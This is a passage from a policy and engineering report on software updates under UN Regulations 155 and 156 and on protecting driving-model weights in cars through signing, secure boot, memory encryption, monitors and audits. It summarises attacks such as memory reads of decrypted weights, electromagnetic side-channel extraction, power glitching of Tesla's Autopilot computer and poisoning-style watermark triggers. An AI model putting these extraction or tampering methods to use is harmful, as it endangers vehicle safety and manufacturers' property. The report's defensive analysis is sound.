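The manufacturer then assesses how the update affects existing approvals. It has to consider whether entries in the authority's file on the design need to change, whether the earlier test results still cover the car, and whether any change to the car's functions affects its approval. The question about test results is the hardest for a retrained network, because training adjusts many weights together. A change meant to alter how the network responds to motorcyclists can also affect how early it recognises a pedestrian. The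 approval tests used the old weights. The manufacturer can repeat them with the new ones, but the regulation does not specify how large a difference in results is acceptable.

If the manufacturer concludes that its approvals are still valid, it records this and can release the update without notifying the authority. If it concludes that the update affects the braking approval, it contacts the authority that granted that approval, which decides whether to extend it and can ask for new tests. If the authority extends the approval or grants a new one, the RXSWIN must change, perhaps to R152-004. Otherwise, R152-003 can remain in use, and the manufacturer adds the new software version and its hash to the register.

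This gives the manufacturer a lot of discretion, and extensions take time and money. Paragraph 9.1.3 of *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) limits that discretion by requiring the authority or its technical service to check the manufacturer's processes and decisions periodically, particularly where the manufacturer chose not to notify an update. This is sensible because no authority could retest every car after every retraining, but an authority may first learn of a questionable decision after thousands of cars have installed the new model.

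Before release, the manufacturer also records:

- the purpose of the update and the systems it may affect
- which of those systems have type approval, and whether they still meet its requirements
- whether it sought approval for the update
- how and under what conditions a car may install the update
- confirmation that installation will be safe and secure, and that the update passed verification and validation

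The manufacturer lists the target cars and checks the update against each car's last known configuration. A car that received a different camera after a repair, for example, may need different model weights. The manufacturer must also have processes that "reasonably prevent" anyone from manipulating the update package before the update begins, and it must protect the delivery system, including during that system's development.

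Before installing the package, the car must have protection against inauthentic, altered or otherwise invalid updates, which in practice means checking a digital signature. It also needs enough power to finish the installation, and to recover if the installation fails. If installation could affect safety, technical measures must ensure that the car is in a suitable state. If installing while driving may be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it prevents the car from being driven during the installation. If the new network requires someone to recalibrate a camera, the update can proceed only if a skilled person is present or controls the process.

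The manufacturer must be able to tell the user the purpose of the update, any changes to the car's functions, how long installation will take and which functions will be unavailable during it. For the retrained network, "better detection of motorcycles" would probably be a sufficient description. The regulation does not require the user's consent. Its definition of a user also includes a fleet manager's staff, so the driver of a company car may never see the notice.

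If the update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Switching off the motorway assistant might be a safe state, but switching off the emergency brake is a poor solution, so the manufacturer has good reason to keep the old model available until the new one works. This complicates protection against downgrades, because the car has to accept the old model after a failed update but should refuse it from an attacker. The regulation does not state whether an outdated model with a genuine signature is an "invalid" update.

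### New weights or a new function?

The number of weights changed does not determine how an update affects an approval, because even a small retraining can invalidate a test result and a large one can leave the approved performance intact. The manufacturer can also add a function without changing the network, by enabling code already in the car.

| Change | What the manufacturer has to consider | Likely result |
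|---|---|---|
| New weights, and the car still performs as it did in the approval tests | Whether the old test results still cover the car | No extension; same RXSWIN, new entry in the register |
| New weights, and the car brakes later for pedestrians than in the approval tests | Whether the system still meets Regulation 152 | The authority decides on an extension; new RXSWIN if it grants one |
| Same weights, but the assistant can now change lanes | A function that was absent or disabled at approval | Extension or new approval; new RXSWIN |
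| New weights for a network that only finds parking spaces on a screen | Whether the update affects any approved system or the car's safe operation | Records only |

A new function is easier for an authority to notice than new weights. The function appears in the manual, in advertising and often as a button on the screen, while a network that recognises pedestrians slightly later looks the same to the driver. The regulation applies the same assessment to both, so control over weights-only updates depends heavily on how thoroughly the manufacturer tests its own model.

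### Integrity without secrecy

Paragraph 7.2.1.1 requires the "authenticity and integrity" of updates to be protected, but not their confidentiality. The regulation's confidentiality requirements cover trade secrets that a manufacturer shows to the authority and the methods it uses to protect its RXSWINs. A manufacturer could sign a driving model, send it to every car unencrypted and still comply with Regulation 156. Anyone who intercepted the package could read the weights, but the car would detect any change to them. If the manufacturer treats the weights as confidential, Regulation 155 partly fills this gap by requiring protection for confidential data sent to the car.

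Updates also make stolen weights more useful. A thief with both the old and the new weights can search for images that only the new network reads correctly, and use them to deceive cars that have not yet installed the update.

Integrity protection is weaker once the model is in the car. Paragraph 7.2.1.2.3 requires the manufacturer to protect the RXSWIN or the software version against unauthorised modification, but this does not necessarily protect the model's weights. If an owner overwrites the weights in the storage chip without changing the version number, the diagnostic port can still show the approved version. The hash in the manufacturer's register would reveal the change only if the car computed a fresh hash of its stored weights and someone compared the two. The manufacturer must be able to verify that the versions on a component match the RXSWIN, but the regulation does not require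 the manufacturer to read back the weights.

### A model that learns in the car

The regulation is written for software that changes when an update package arrives. Many manufacturers could improve their models this way, by collecting recordings from customers' cars, retraining on their own servers and sending out the result. The new model would still arrive as a package if each car computed proposed changes to the weights, because a server would combine those changes and send the resulting model back to the cars.

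The duties attached to a software update do not clearly apply to a model that adjusts its own weights while driving, because the car receives no update package and nobody issues a new version. The regulation does not forbid such a model, but every car's weights would soon differ from those in the register, and their hash would no longer match the recorded one. Two cars with the same RXSWIN could respond differently to the same pedestrian. The manufacturer could restrict learning to a small part of the model, but it would still have to persuade the authority that the original tests covered whatever the car might learn.

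A separate UN working group on AI may take this up. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group is collecting definitions and examples of AI in regulated safety systems for a reference document, which it plans to submit to WP.29's June 2027 session. The summary of its work does not mention learning in the vehicle.

### The 01 series and ISO 24089

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the 01 series of amendments, which WP.29 adopted in November 2025 as the regulation's first major revision, makes the RXSWIN mandatory for software updates after registration. A paper for the task force's June 2026 meeting, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, interprets this as requiring an identifier for every type approval assessed during the update. Systems for which the manufacturer plans no updates are exempt, but a driving model will rarely be one of them.

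The manufacturer's declaration and certificate must state which series they refer to, because the manufacturer may have to change its SUMS to meet the new requirements (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025)).

In September 2026 Japan asked whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval should have access to the manufacturer's register, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the question remains open. Without access, an inspector in another country could read R152-004 from a car but could not look up the network it refers to. Japan also proposed that a manufacturer who keeps RXSWINs outside the car should no longer have to declare its software versions, only how they correspond to the RXSWINs. By November it had revised the proposal to keep the declaration and add a link from the versions in the car to the RXSWIN.

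Regulation 156 has its own interpretation document, which explains the requirements and what a manufacturer can offer as evidence. A revision to match the 01 series went to WP.29's June 2026 session. GlobalAutoRegs describes the revision as non-mandatory guidance on updates after registration, covering their effect on compliance, documentation, security and the information given to users. The description doesn't mention retrained networks. For those, the most useful guidance would be how much a model's behaviour can change before the old test results are no longer valid.

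The document also refers to ISO 24089:2023, the engineering standard for software updates in road vehicles. WP.29 added a mapping between the standard and the regulation in March 2025. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls ISO 24089 the closest applicable standard, so the standard's role resembles that of ISO/SAE 21434 under Regulation 155. It gives a manufacturer an accepted way to organise its processes and evidence, but the manufacturer still has to show the authority that it meets each requirement of the regulation.

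### Software identification in the braking and steering rules

Regulation 156 can require a manufacturer to track its software, but the tests that a driving model must pass are in other regulations. In November 2025 WP.29 therefore adopted standard wording on software identification in R.E.3, a resolution that collects common provisions for vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would have to give the technical service enough information to identify "all hardware and software that have an influence on performance", and the test report would include this information. A perception network that triggers the emergency brake influences performance, so the report on a braking test would identify the version tested. This would make it easier to challenge a manufacturer that later claimed new weights made no difference.

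The wording has legal effect only once it is in the individual regulations. A 2026 proposal would insert it into more than a dozen of them, including Regulation 79 on steering, Regulation 152, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and Regulation 171 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026)). The proposal would also let a manufacturer obtain separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones. This would help a carmaker that switches to a better camera halfway through production and then has to maintain two sets of model weights. Under another provision, production would not count as definitively discontinued while the manufacturer still seeks approval extensions for updates to registered cars, so it could keep improving a driving model after the last car left the factory.

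GRVA discussed the proposal in September 2026 but did not adopt it, and asked for the amended text at its next session. OICA and CLEPA want to remove a requirement that systems under Regulations 157 and 171 comply with the 01 series or later (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*). In February, OICA had questioned whether putting RXSWIN provisions in every regulation adds anything, since this could create circular references between the regulations (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026)). The provisions would add something for driving models, because Regulation 156 alone does not require the braking test report to record which version of the network was tested.

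The task force's draft mandate also mentions possibly sorting updates into categories. If one category covered retrained models and listed the tests a manufacturer has to repeat, the authority would no longer have to rely on the manufacturer to judge when new weights are different enough to matter.

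## How are perception and planning networks protected in the vehicle?

A carmaker can sign and encrypt a driving model, let the car run only verified software, and isolate or encrypt the memory that holds the weights. Chip makers sell hardware for most of these protections, but in their public documentation they describe protecting software in general and largely leave the carmaker to protect the model file. The protection is weakest while the network runs, because the accelerator needs the decrypted weights.

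Three chip makers publish enough about their driving computers to compare them. NVIDIA supplies the DriveOS operating system with its DRIVE AGX Thor computer. AMD makes the Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 chips, and Texas Instruments makes the Jacinto 7 family, which includes the TDA4 chips.

### The model package and its keys

Before a model leaves the manufacturer, an engineer can compute a hash of the compiled file, sign the hash with a private key and encrypt the whole package. The car checks the signature with the matching public key, then decrypts and installs the file. The signature check lets the car reject a package that an attacker has altered in transit or forged. Encryption prevents someone who copies the package in transit or from the storage chip from reading the model. Neither helps if the attacker has stolen the manufacturer's keys or poisoned the training data.

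NVIDIA's documentation for this step does name model files. The company's TensorRT software compiles a trained network into an "engine", a file prepared for a particular chip. NVIDIA's *Cybersecurity Disclosures* for TensorRT-RTX, a version of this software, makes developers responsible for keeping their models secret and intact, and suggests encryption and digital signatures. It also warns that someone may be able to reconstruct the original model from the engine file, even if the developer encrypted the original. A supplier that encrypts the network it delivers therefore gains little if the carmaker stores the compiled engine unencrypted.

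For cars, NVIDIA includes TensorRT 11 in DriveOS 7.2.5 rather than the related TensorRT-RTX. NVIDIA's general TensorRT guidance, *Security Considerations*, calls engines "executable artifacts" and treats loading one from an untrusted source as equivalent to running an untrusted program. It advises developers who build engines on one machine for use on others to send them over a signed, integrity-checked channel, but it does not cover encryption. The guidance also weakens any argument a carmaker might make under Regulation 155 that a weights file is data rather than software, at least once the weights are compiled into an engine.

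Texas Instruments leaves the encryption to its customers too. A user on the company's support forum asked whether TIDL, the software that runs networks on the TDA4VM chip, supports encrypted networks. The respondent said it does not and that they knew of no comparable software that did. A customer could encrypt the model and decrypt it on the device just before passing it to TIDL. The thread is undated, so Texas Instruments may have added the feature since.

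The chip maker Hailo is more optimistic about compiled files. A reply in the community forum thread *Are there any specific methods or tools recommended for encrypting HEF files* states that Hailo's format does not expose the weights "in a usable form", but leaves protection against theft to the host computer, through measures such as secure boot and file encryption. An unpublished file format slows a thief down, but anyone who works it out can read every file that uses it. It is therefore safer to assume that NVIDIA's warning about its own engine files applies to Hailo's files too.

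An encrypted model also needs a well-protected key. A hardware security module (HSM) decrypts data without releasing the key. *AMD Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 for Vision and Automotive* (Knopp, Chu and Ahmad, 2024) describes a unit in AMD's chips that handles encryption, authentication and key management while the system runs. Texas Instruments (2022) has each TDA4 customer supply a 256-bit key to decrypt start-up software and a 4,096-bit key to authenticate it. The chip stores key material in eFuses, microscopic fuses that a factory can burn only once. NVIDIA's *Security Framework* describes services that protect root keys and let applications hand cryptographic work to security hardware.

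A carmaker could use any of these to decrypt a driving model, although their makers describe using them for start-up software, root keys and device settings. An HSM does not protect the model if an attacker controls the software that has permission to use it, because the attacker can then request decryption as the driving software does, without learning the key.

### Verified software from power-on

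Secure boot is meant to keep hostile software from reaching that position. Code built permanently into the chip checks the signature of the first program, that program checks the next, and so on until the operating system is running. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Boot Flow* describes two small processors that start before the main one, including a security controller that manages keys. NVIDIA and the carmaker both sign the earliest programs, and the carmaker signs the later ones. The checks also cover the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the root filesystem (which holds the system's files). This stops an owner from installing an altered system that copies the model after decryption.

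NVIDIA (2025) also lists support for checking start-up software with XMSS, a signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. This is a sensible precaution for a product that may be on the road for decades.

The start-up checks do not automatically cover the driving model. NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries* lists the software that DriveOS authenticates and can decrypt at start-up, such as firmware and operating-system kernels, and the list includes no model files. A model can still get the benefit of the chain if the carmaker stores it in the right place. According to NVIDIA's *Linux Security Hardening*, DriveOS can protect its root filesystem with dm-verity, which works as follows:

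- A tool divides the filesystem into blocks, computes a hash of each, and combines the hashes in a tree until only one remains.
- The verified start-up software includes this root hash.
- Whenever the computer reads a block, the kernel checks its hash against the tree and refuses to return the block if it has changed.

A model stored in this filesystem has the same protection as the operating system, even against an owner who rewrites the storage chip directly. Annex 5 does not expressly require this start-up check. However, the protected filesystem is read-only, so a carmaker that wants to replace the model without replacing the system may put it in a writable partition instead. dm-verity doesn't check that partition, so the driving software has to verify the model's signature itself.

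Dm-verity does not keep data secret either. NVIDIA describes disk encryption for that purpose, but offers the setup only as a reference sample. It expects every company that contributes software to identify its own assets and specify how to protect them. The carmaker or model supplier therefore has to identify the weights as an asset before anyone will encrypt them.

### Debug ports and old versions

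An open debug port would expose the decrypted weights in the processor's memory. Texas Instruments keeps this port locked on its deployed processors, and only authenticated software can open it. NVIDIA says production versions of DriveOS remove debugging tools and disable remote login and the serial console, a text connection for engineers.

The lock stops a thief who only plugs in a cable. But manufacturers also need to examine faulty computers, and NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* covers how to bypass secure boot safely for diagnostics. Someone who stole the authorisation for such a bypass could use it to extract the networks. The lock can also fail if physical interference stops the chip from checking it correctly.

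Rollback protection stops downgrades to older software that would still pass a signature check. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes how the computer compares a program's version with a stored minimum during start-up. The manufacturer raises that minimum when an older version becomes too dangerous to accept. DriveOS 7 makes this comparison for the filesystem. NVIDIA's *Version Control and Anti-Rollback* lists an "opt-in fuse", which suggests that the carmaker has to switch on part of the protection.

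If the driving model is in the checked filesystem, the filesystem's version number covers it. A model updated separately needs its own minimum version, enforced by a check that the carmaker has to build. The car should raise the minimum only after the new model has started successfully, so that it can return to the old one if the update fails. An attacker could still reinstall the old model in the short time before the minimum rises, but that is better than leaving the car without a working model.

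### Why the accelerator needs readable weights

A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. A single step looks like this:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Ordinary encryption replaces each weight with an unrelated number, so the weights must be decrypted before the network can compute with them. The safest place to do this would be inside the accelerator, but a large network does not fit there. According to Knopp and colleagues, AMD's largest Versal chip of this generation has 290 megabits (about 36 megabytes) of on-die memory. A network with 100 million one-byte weights needs 100 megabytes, so most of it has to stay in separate memory chips.

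In the simplest design, software decrypts the whole model when the car starts and leaves the weights readable in working memory. This protects the model from a thief who has only the storage chip, but not from anyone who can read the memory of a running computer. Naskar (2026) showed this in *Tessera* on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded NVIDIA computer whose processor and accelerator share memory. The attack required administrator rights but no further security flaw, and it recovered every byte of the weights of three small networks, two for images and one for text.

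DriveOS restricts the interface that Naskar used, so the same attempt could well fail on a car computer. But the readable weights would still be in memory, and the restriction is a kernel setting, so someone who controls the kernel can get around it.

### Isolating or encrypting the memory

A trusted execution environment gives sensitive software its own memory, which the main operating system cannot read. It takes in the encrypted model and the camera image and outputs only the result. This protects both from an attacker with administrator rights on the main system, but the accelerator is often outside the protected area.

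*TEE-X* (2026) runs vision networks in TrustZone, the trusted execution environment of Arm processors. It does the calculations on the main processor, because using the graphics processor could expose the weights, and it compresses the weights to save protected memory. A car that did the same would lose most of its computing power. AMD estimated before production that the accelerator in its largest chip could perform 184 trillion eight-bit operations a second, far more than the main processor can.

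*Amulet* (2025) lets the graphics processor run a disguised version of the network. It is 1.5 to 3 times as fast as earlier methods that split a network between protected and unprotected hardware, but those methods are slow, and Amulet still adds some overhead. Its security depends on nobody finding a way to undo the disguise.

Memory encryption allows full use of the accelerator. The memory controller encrypts everything that leaves the chip and decrypts it on the way back. AMD's *DDR Memory Controller for DDR5, LPDDR5, and LPDDR5X* (2026) describes this as an option for the Versal chips. Encryption prevents someone from reading the data by tapping the wires between the chips or removing the memory. It does not stop hostile software on the main processor, because the controller decrypts the data for any part of the chip that is allowed to read that address. Texas Instruments' *Security Enablers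 on Jacinto 7 Processors* (2021) lists memory protection as a feature. NVIDIA's DriveOS feature list mentions encryption only for the record of faulty memory pages, not for working memory as a whole.

Tessera, Naskar's own design, would close the gap by moving decryption to a point between the memory and the accelerator. For each block of 64 bytes, it computes:

readable weights = encrypted weights ⊕ AES(key, nonce, block number)

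AES is a standard encryption method, the nonce is a number chosen for each model, and ⊕ flips the bits of the encrypted weights wherever the AES result has a 1. The block number comes from the memory address, which the unit has as soon as the accelerator requests the data, so the unit can do the slow part of the calculation while the memory is still responding. The weights become readable only inside the accelerator's own memory, which the main processor cannot access.

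This design would stop both the software attack and attempts to tap the wires, but nobody has built the chip yet. The formula also doesn't prevent tampering. If an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted weights in memory, the same bit of the decrypted weights flips too. For example, flipping the top bit of a one-byte weight with the value 3 changes it to −125. An attacker could damage the network this way without having the key or knowing the weights, so the design needs a separate integrity check.

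### Delay, memory and energy

Integrity checks account for much of the overhead of protecting memory. Each block of data needs an authentication code, a short value used to detect changes, and the computer must fetch these codes along with the weights. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) compares two existing schemes, SGX and MGX, with an unprotected accelerator.

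| Scheme | Slowdown with 64-byte blocks | Slowdown with 512-byte blocks |
|---|---|---|
| SGX | 22.04% | 8.49% |
| MGX | 10.93% | 4.28% |

If a perception network takes 30 milliseconds to process each image and the camera delivers one every 33, the slowest scheme would raise the processing time to 36.6 milliseconds and the network would fall behind. The fastest would raise it to only 31.3, so the network would keep up. A carmaker could also buy a faster chip or train a smaller network, so protection draws on the same budget as better perception.

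Larger blocks help because they need fewer codes. The paper's own scheme uses one code per network layer and keeps the codes on the chip, so the extra memory traffic is negligible. An earlier design, *SeDA* (2025), reduced the overhead of protection by 12.29% on an accelerator for embedded devices.

Naskar projects that Tessera would reduce the memory's speed by only 1.6%, but the supporting measurements are indirect. On an Intel processor, computing the AES result for 64 bytes took 4.2 nanoseconds and fetching data from memory took 71.6, so the calculation finishes long before the first block arrives. After that, at the projected 22.1 gigabytes a second, a new block follows about every 2.9 nanoseconds, so the decryption unit would have to work on several blocks at once, as the design intends. Testing whether it can do so at this speed requires a real chip.

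Reserved protected memory is unavailable to other software even when the network is idle. In Naskar's example, reserving 2 of a device's 8 gigabytes leaves 6 for everything else. Energy use also matters, particularly in an electric car. Naskar calculates that Tessera would save more than 22 millijoules per run compared with encryption that has to fetch whole 4-kilobyte pages. At 30 images a second, the saving is about 0.7 watts, which is very little compared with what the car's motor uses, but it also reduces the heat that a sealed control unit has to get rid of.

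### Checks while the car is driving

Dm-verity checks a model when the computer reads it from storage, so it doesn't detect later changes to the copy in working memory. DriveOS also supports error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits and detects double ones. This protects against random faults but not against hostile software that writes a new value in the normal way, because the memory system then computes new check bits to match.

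A check against deliberate changes needs a reference that the attacker cannot rewrite, such as the per-layer codes kept on the chip. The accelerator recomputes the code for the weights it has fetched and compares it with the stored one. This detects changes made to the weights after loading, but not a model that was already wrong when the manufacturer computed the codes. If a check fails at motorway speed, the car needs a backup system or enough time to hand control to the driver before it can stop running the network.

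An independent monitor examines the network's output instead of its weights. It checks the planned path against other measurements, such as radar distances, and rejects a path that would lead to a collision. Because the cause of the error doesn't matter, a monitor can help against tampering, data poisoning and evasion, but not against copying.

AMD's *Automated Driving Domain Controller with Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2* describes such an arrangement. The application processors decide on the next manoeuvre, the system checks the decision redundantly, and a separate group of real-time processors passes it on to the vehicle. Knopp and colleagues assign perception and planning to ASIL B and safety-critical decisions to ASIL D, the highest of the four safety levels in ISO 26262. The carmaker can therefore apply its most rigorous engineering to a small, understandable program rather than to a network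 with millions of weights.

AMD doesn't specify what the redundant check compares, and the value of the check depends on that. If the monitor gets its list of obstacles from a network that failed to detect a stationary lorry, it can approve a path through the lorry. The monitor needs its own sensor or perception method. Even then, it has to tolerate some disagreement so that the car doesn't brake for every false radar echo, and an attacker can try to stay within that tolerance.

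### What the makers document and what they leave out

The makers address model files directly only when they discuss signing and encrypting packages. Their other measures protect a model if the carmaker puts it in the protected software, storage or memory.

| Measure | Makers that document it | Does the documentation name model files? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model package | NVIDIA | Yes, as the developer's responsibility |
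| Encrypted model package | NVIDIA; Texas Instruments in a forum reply | Yes, as the developer's responsibility |
| Protected keys | NVIDIA, AMD, Texas Instruments | No, only keys and software in general |
| Secure boot | NVIDIA, AMD, Texas Instruments | No, only start-up software |
| Locked debug access | NVIDIA, Texas Instruments | No |
| Rollback protection | NVIDIA | No, only system software and the filesystem |
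| Integrity check on storage | NVIDIA | No, but it covers a model in the checked filesystem |
| Memory encryption | AMD | No, it applies to memory contents in general |
| Check on driving decisions | AMD | No, it concerns the output |

*Production Deployment* (2026), the chapter of NVIDIA's newest guide where a carmaker would look first, does not fill these gaps. Updated in August 2026, it has headings on start-up time, burning fuses and the security framework, but none on model files. NVIDIA may tell its customers more in private. Its DriveOS feature list carries a notice that NVIDIA provides it under a non-disclosure agreement, although the document is on the company's public website.

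NVIDIA also states that its platform for cars targets CAL 4, the highest cybersecurity assurance level in ISO/SAE 21434. CAL 4 concerns how rigorously NVIDIA works on the platform and does not cover whether a carmaker encrypts the model it later stores there.

Carmakers disclose even less. Audi describes its management systems and audits, and says it protects vehicles and their electronics against unauthorised access from the design stage onwards. It does not mention driving models, encryption of weights or the hardware that holds its keys. Regulation 155 requires it to show such details to an approval authority, but not to the public. Carmakers have a reasonable case for discretion, since a precise description would save an attacker some work. But buyers, insurers and outside researchers cannot tell whether a given car has any of the protections in the table.

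General advice on AI security doesn't always suit cars either. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a presentation for the testing company DEKRA, Wallace Ruiz recommends protecting against model theft with access control, detection and limits on the rate of queries. Rate limits work for an online service because the operator can slow down a customer who sends too many queries. But a perception network has to process every camera frame, so an owner with access to its outputs can record as many as they can store.

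### Watermarks as evidence after a theft

A watermark can help a model's owner prove that a suspect model is a copy, though it does not prevent copying. The chip maker NXP offers a tool that adds a watermark during training. According to NXP's *eIQ Model Watermarking Technology*, the tool places a secret drawing on pictures of one class of object and labels them as another class. A network trained on these pictures recognises ordinary objects correctly but gives the assigned wrong label when the drawing is present, which an unrelated network would be unlikely to do.

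The strength of the evidence depends on how rarely the agreed answer occurs by chance. If an unrelated network would give that answer for one picture in ten, and the suspect network gives it for ten out of ten, the probability of a coincidence is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because ten pictures with the same drawing are not ten independent tests.

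NXP states that its watermark adds no computing time and does not reduce accuracy. But it uses the same method as the BSI's example of data poisoning, in which a yellow note on a traffic sign makes the network misread the sign. This hardly matters in a photo app, but in a driving model the manufacturer would be installing a deliberate error that anyone who learned the secret drawing could trigger with a sticker. A carmaker would have to choose two classes that the network can confuse without affecting the car's path, such as two kinds of litter bin.

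The owner also has to get an answer from the suspect network. That is easy if the thief offers it as an online service. If the network is inside a competitor's car, the owner might see only the car's movements or a simplified picture on the dashboard, and neither would reveal a harmless confusion between two kinds of bin. The thief can also retrain the network on new recordings, which may weaken the watermark. Someone who trains an imitation on the original's outputs may never show the original the drawing, and then the imitation has little chance to learn the agreed answer.

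Even a perfect match shows only that one model derives from another. The owner still needs other evidence to establish whether the copy came from a scrapped control unit, a supplier's server or a former employee, and therefore who broke which rule.

### What researchers have recovered from real hardware

The BSI evaluated 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in cars from February 2024 to March 2025, according to heise online's *BSI* (2025). Most involved weaknesses that required physical access or at least proximity, and 18 involved weaknesses that attackers could reach over the internet. Of the 59 reports the BSI classified by origin, 46 came from security analyses or research. Criminal exploitation was still rather rare.

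The best-documented attack on a driving computer targeted Tesla's Autopilot. Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented it in December 2023 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers. They gained full administrator rights by briefly disturbing the computer's power supply. According to the summary of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, they could extract arbitrary code and user data. They also obtained the unique key the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

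Notebookcheck reported that the attack took three students with time, specialised knowledge and about 600 euros' worth of tools. It also reported that they activated a hidden setting called "Elon mode", which gives the user more control over the driving functions. Neither account lists the weights of Tesla's networks among what the students recovered. Someone who can extract arbitrary code and data with administrator rights would probably get the weights too, unless Tesla encrypts them separately and decrypts them where even an administrator cannot read them.

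An update could repair only part of this. The same team had earlier attacked Tesla's entertainment computer, and its slides for the Black Hat security conference (2023) noted that Tesla could fix software vulnerabilities over the air. An attack on the power supply, however, exploits how the chip behaves when the voltage drops. Tesla could add repeated checks to software it can still change, and its servers could refuse a key known to be stolen, but an update cannot replace a circuit in cars already on the road or change code built permanently into the chip. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues later described the Autopilot computer's architecture in more detail, and gave the large amounts of data in the system as one reason for studying it.

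A thief may not need to get into the computer to steal a network's weights. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes an attack in which researchers recovered weights from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, by measuring the electromagnetic field near its graphics processor. For each weight, the method compares the measurements with what each possible value would produce and keeps the value that fits best. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that this took about 15 million measurements over 10 days. The researchers had physical access to the device, knew the network's structure and could choose its inputs.

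Someone with a scrapped control unit could easily spend ten days stealing a model this way, though a driving model could take much longer if it has far more weights. Its structure may also be secret, and the inputs would be harder to choose if the car's computer accepted images only from authenticated cameras. NVIDIA lists camera authentication among the features of DriveOS 7, presumably to keep false images out of a moving car, but it could also slow down this kind of theft.

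Memory encryption does not stop the attack, because the signal comes from the arithmetic on decrypted weights. One of AMD's encryption modes resists such measurements, but that resistance protects the encryption and not the network's calculations. An update might blur the signal by reordering the calculations or adding random ones, though this would slow the network somewhat. The chip would still emit a field, so a complete fix would need different hardware or shielding.

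These results show that outsiders can read what is stored on a driving computer or an embedded chip. Tampering with a driving model would be harder, because the altered weights would have to pass any checks the car makes. The Berlin team changed settings on the Autopilot computer, and its attack on the entertainment computer allowed changes to the root filesystem and temporarily unlocked paid features. Neither attack altered model weights, but someone with full administrator rights could attempt it.

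How long such a change lasted would depend on the measures described above. If the weights are in a filesystem that the car verifies on every read, a changed copy in working memory disappears at the next start, and the attacker has to repeat the attack. If the weights are in a writable partition without a signature check, the change stays until the next update replaces the file. An owner who altered the model can refuse that update.

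## What do approval authorities and auditors check, and does it reach the model?

An approval authority reads the manufacturer's documents, questions its staff and tests some of the protections on a vehicle. These checks cover a driving model only if the manufacturer has listed it as something to protect or an auditor thinks to ask about it. German researchers have tried auditing the neural network itself, but they tested how easily it makes mistakes and did not test whether someone could easily copy it.

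Regulation 155 leaves much of the procedure to each authority. Italy has published its own, with forms, time limits and pass marks.

### Italy's two examinations

The Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport's July 2022 guidelines set out separate procedures for auditing the CSMS and assessing the vehicle type.

| | CSMS audit | Assessment of the vehicle type |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | A commission from the approval authority | A technical service |
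| Team | Two or three people | Two or three people |
| Longest total duration | 21 days | 17 days |
| Time on site | Up to 5 days | Up to 3 days, plus 2 for repeating tests |
| Requirements scored | 14 | 8 |
| Pass | Average of at least 1.7 and no zero | The same, plus satisfactory tests |
| Average from 1.4 to just under 1.7, no zero | Corrections and one more audit | Fail |

The examiners give a requirement 2 points if the manufacturer meets it in practice, 1 if the process is incomplete, undocumented or used only occasionally, and 0 if it is missing. A company can score 1 on four of the 14 requirements in the CSMS audit and still pass. It can score 1 on a fifth if an outside firm carried out its tests, because that earns an extra point. These can include both risk identification and testing, which largely determine whether anyone at the company thinks about the driving model.

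### What the auditors read and ask

For both examinations, the manufacturer provides a folder of documents and a compliance matrix, a table showing where its documents meet each requirement. The commission then visits the company, partly to read papers too confidential to send. It returns for a surveillance audit at least once every twelve months.

Several of Italy's criteria would help an auditor ask about a driving model. A company falls short if it documents only certain types of asset or keeps an incomplete inventory. For a satisfactory result, it must have listed all assets "relevant to the secure operation of its vehicle types". A network that determines when the car brakes belongs on that list, so an auditor could simply ask whether the inventory has an entry for the network's weights and who is responsible for them.

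Another passage makes it harder to ask about theft of a model before it reaches the car. The requirement on internal processes covers processes relevant to the security of vehicle types and, according to the guidelines, is not meant to cover a company's entire information security system. A manufacturer could cite this to keep its training servers out of the audit.

The auditors' background also matters, because much depends on what they think to ask. Italy's guidelines require a cybersecurity expert to have a degree in engineering, architecture or an equivalent subject, five years in a technical service and a course of at least 40 hours on Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434. They do not require experience with machine learning. Someone with this training should know to ask about cryptographic keys and debug ports, but may not know that a car's owner can imitate a neural network by recording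 its outputs.

When assessing a vehicle type, the technical service reads the risk assessment, the reasons for each protection and the manufacturer's test results. The manufacturer has to explain what it tested and how, who did the work and what counted as success. If the authority does not get enough information to assess the vehicle's security, it must refuse approval under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union. An assessor therefore has considerable leverage over a carmaker that will not discuss its driving model.

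The Italian guidelines also explain the term "critical elements", which Regulation 155 leaves undefined. An element may be critical if it contributes to safety, environmental protection or theft protection, provides connectivity, or is important for sharing information within the car. A driving model qualifies because it contributes to safety. "Theft protection" presumably refers to theft of the car rather than the model. The manufacturer should be able to justify why it did or did not treat an element as critical, so an assessor can ask why the driving computer was left out.

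However, the guidelines allow a manufacturer to consider a threat from Annex 5 and rate it "not relevant" or "negligible". If the risk is negligible, the manufacturer can argue that no protection is needed. A short entry beside row 19.1, which covers software theft, could therefore be enough to justify having no protection against it, unless the assessor disputes the rating.

The report form has one line for each of the eight requirements, with a score and a reference to an annex. The line on risk assessment refers to all of Part A of Annex 5, and the form has no separate lines for individual threats or components. So an official in another country who read only the completed form could not tell whether anyone had considered the driving model.

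### Which protections get tested?

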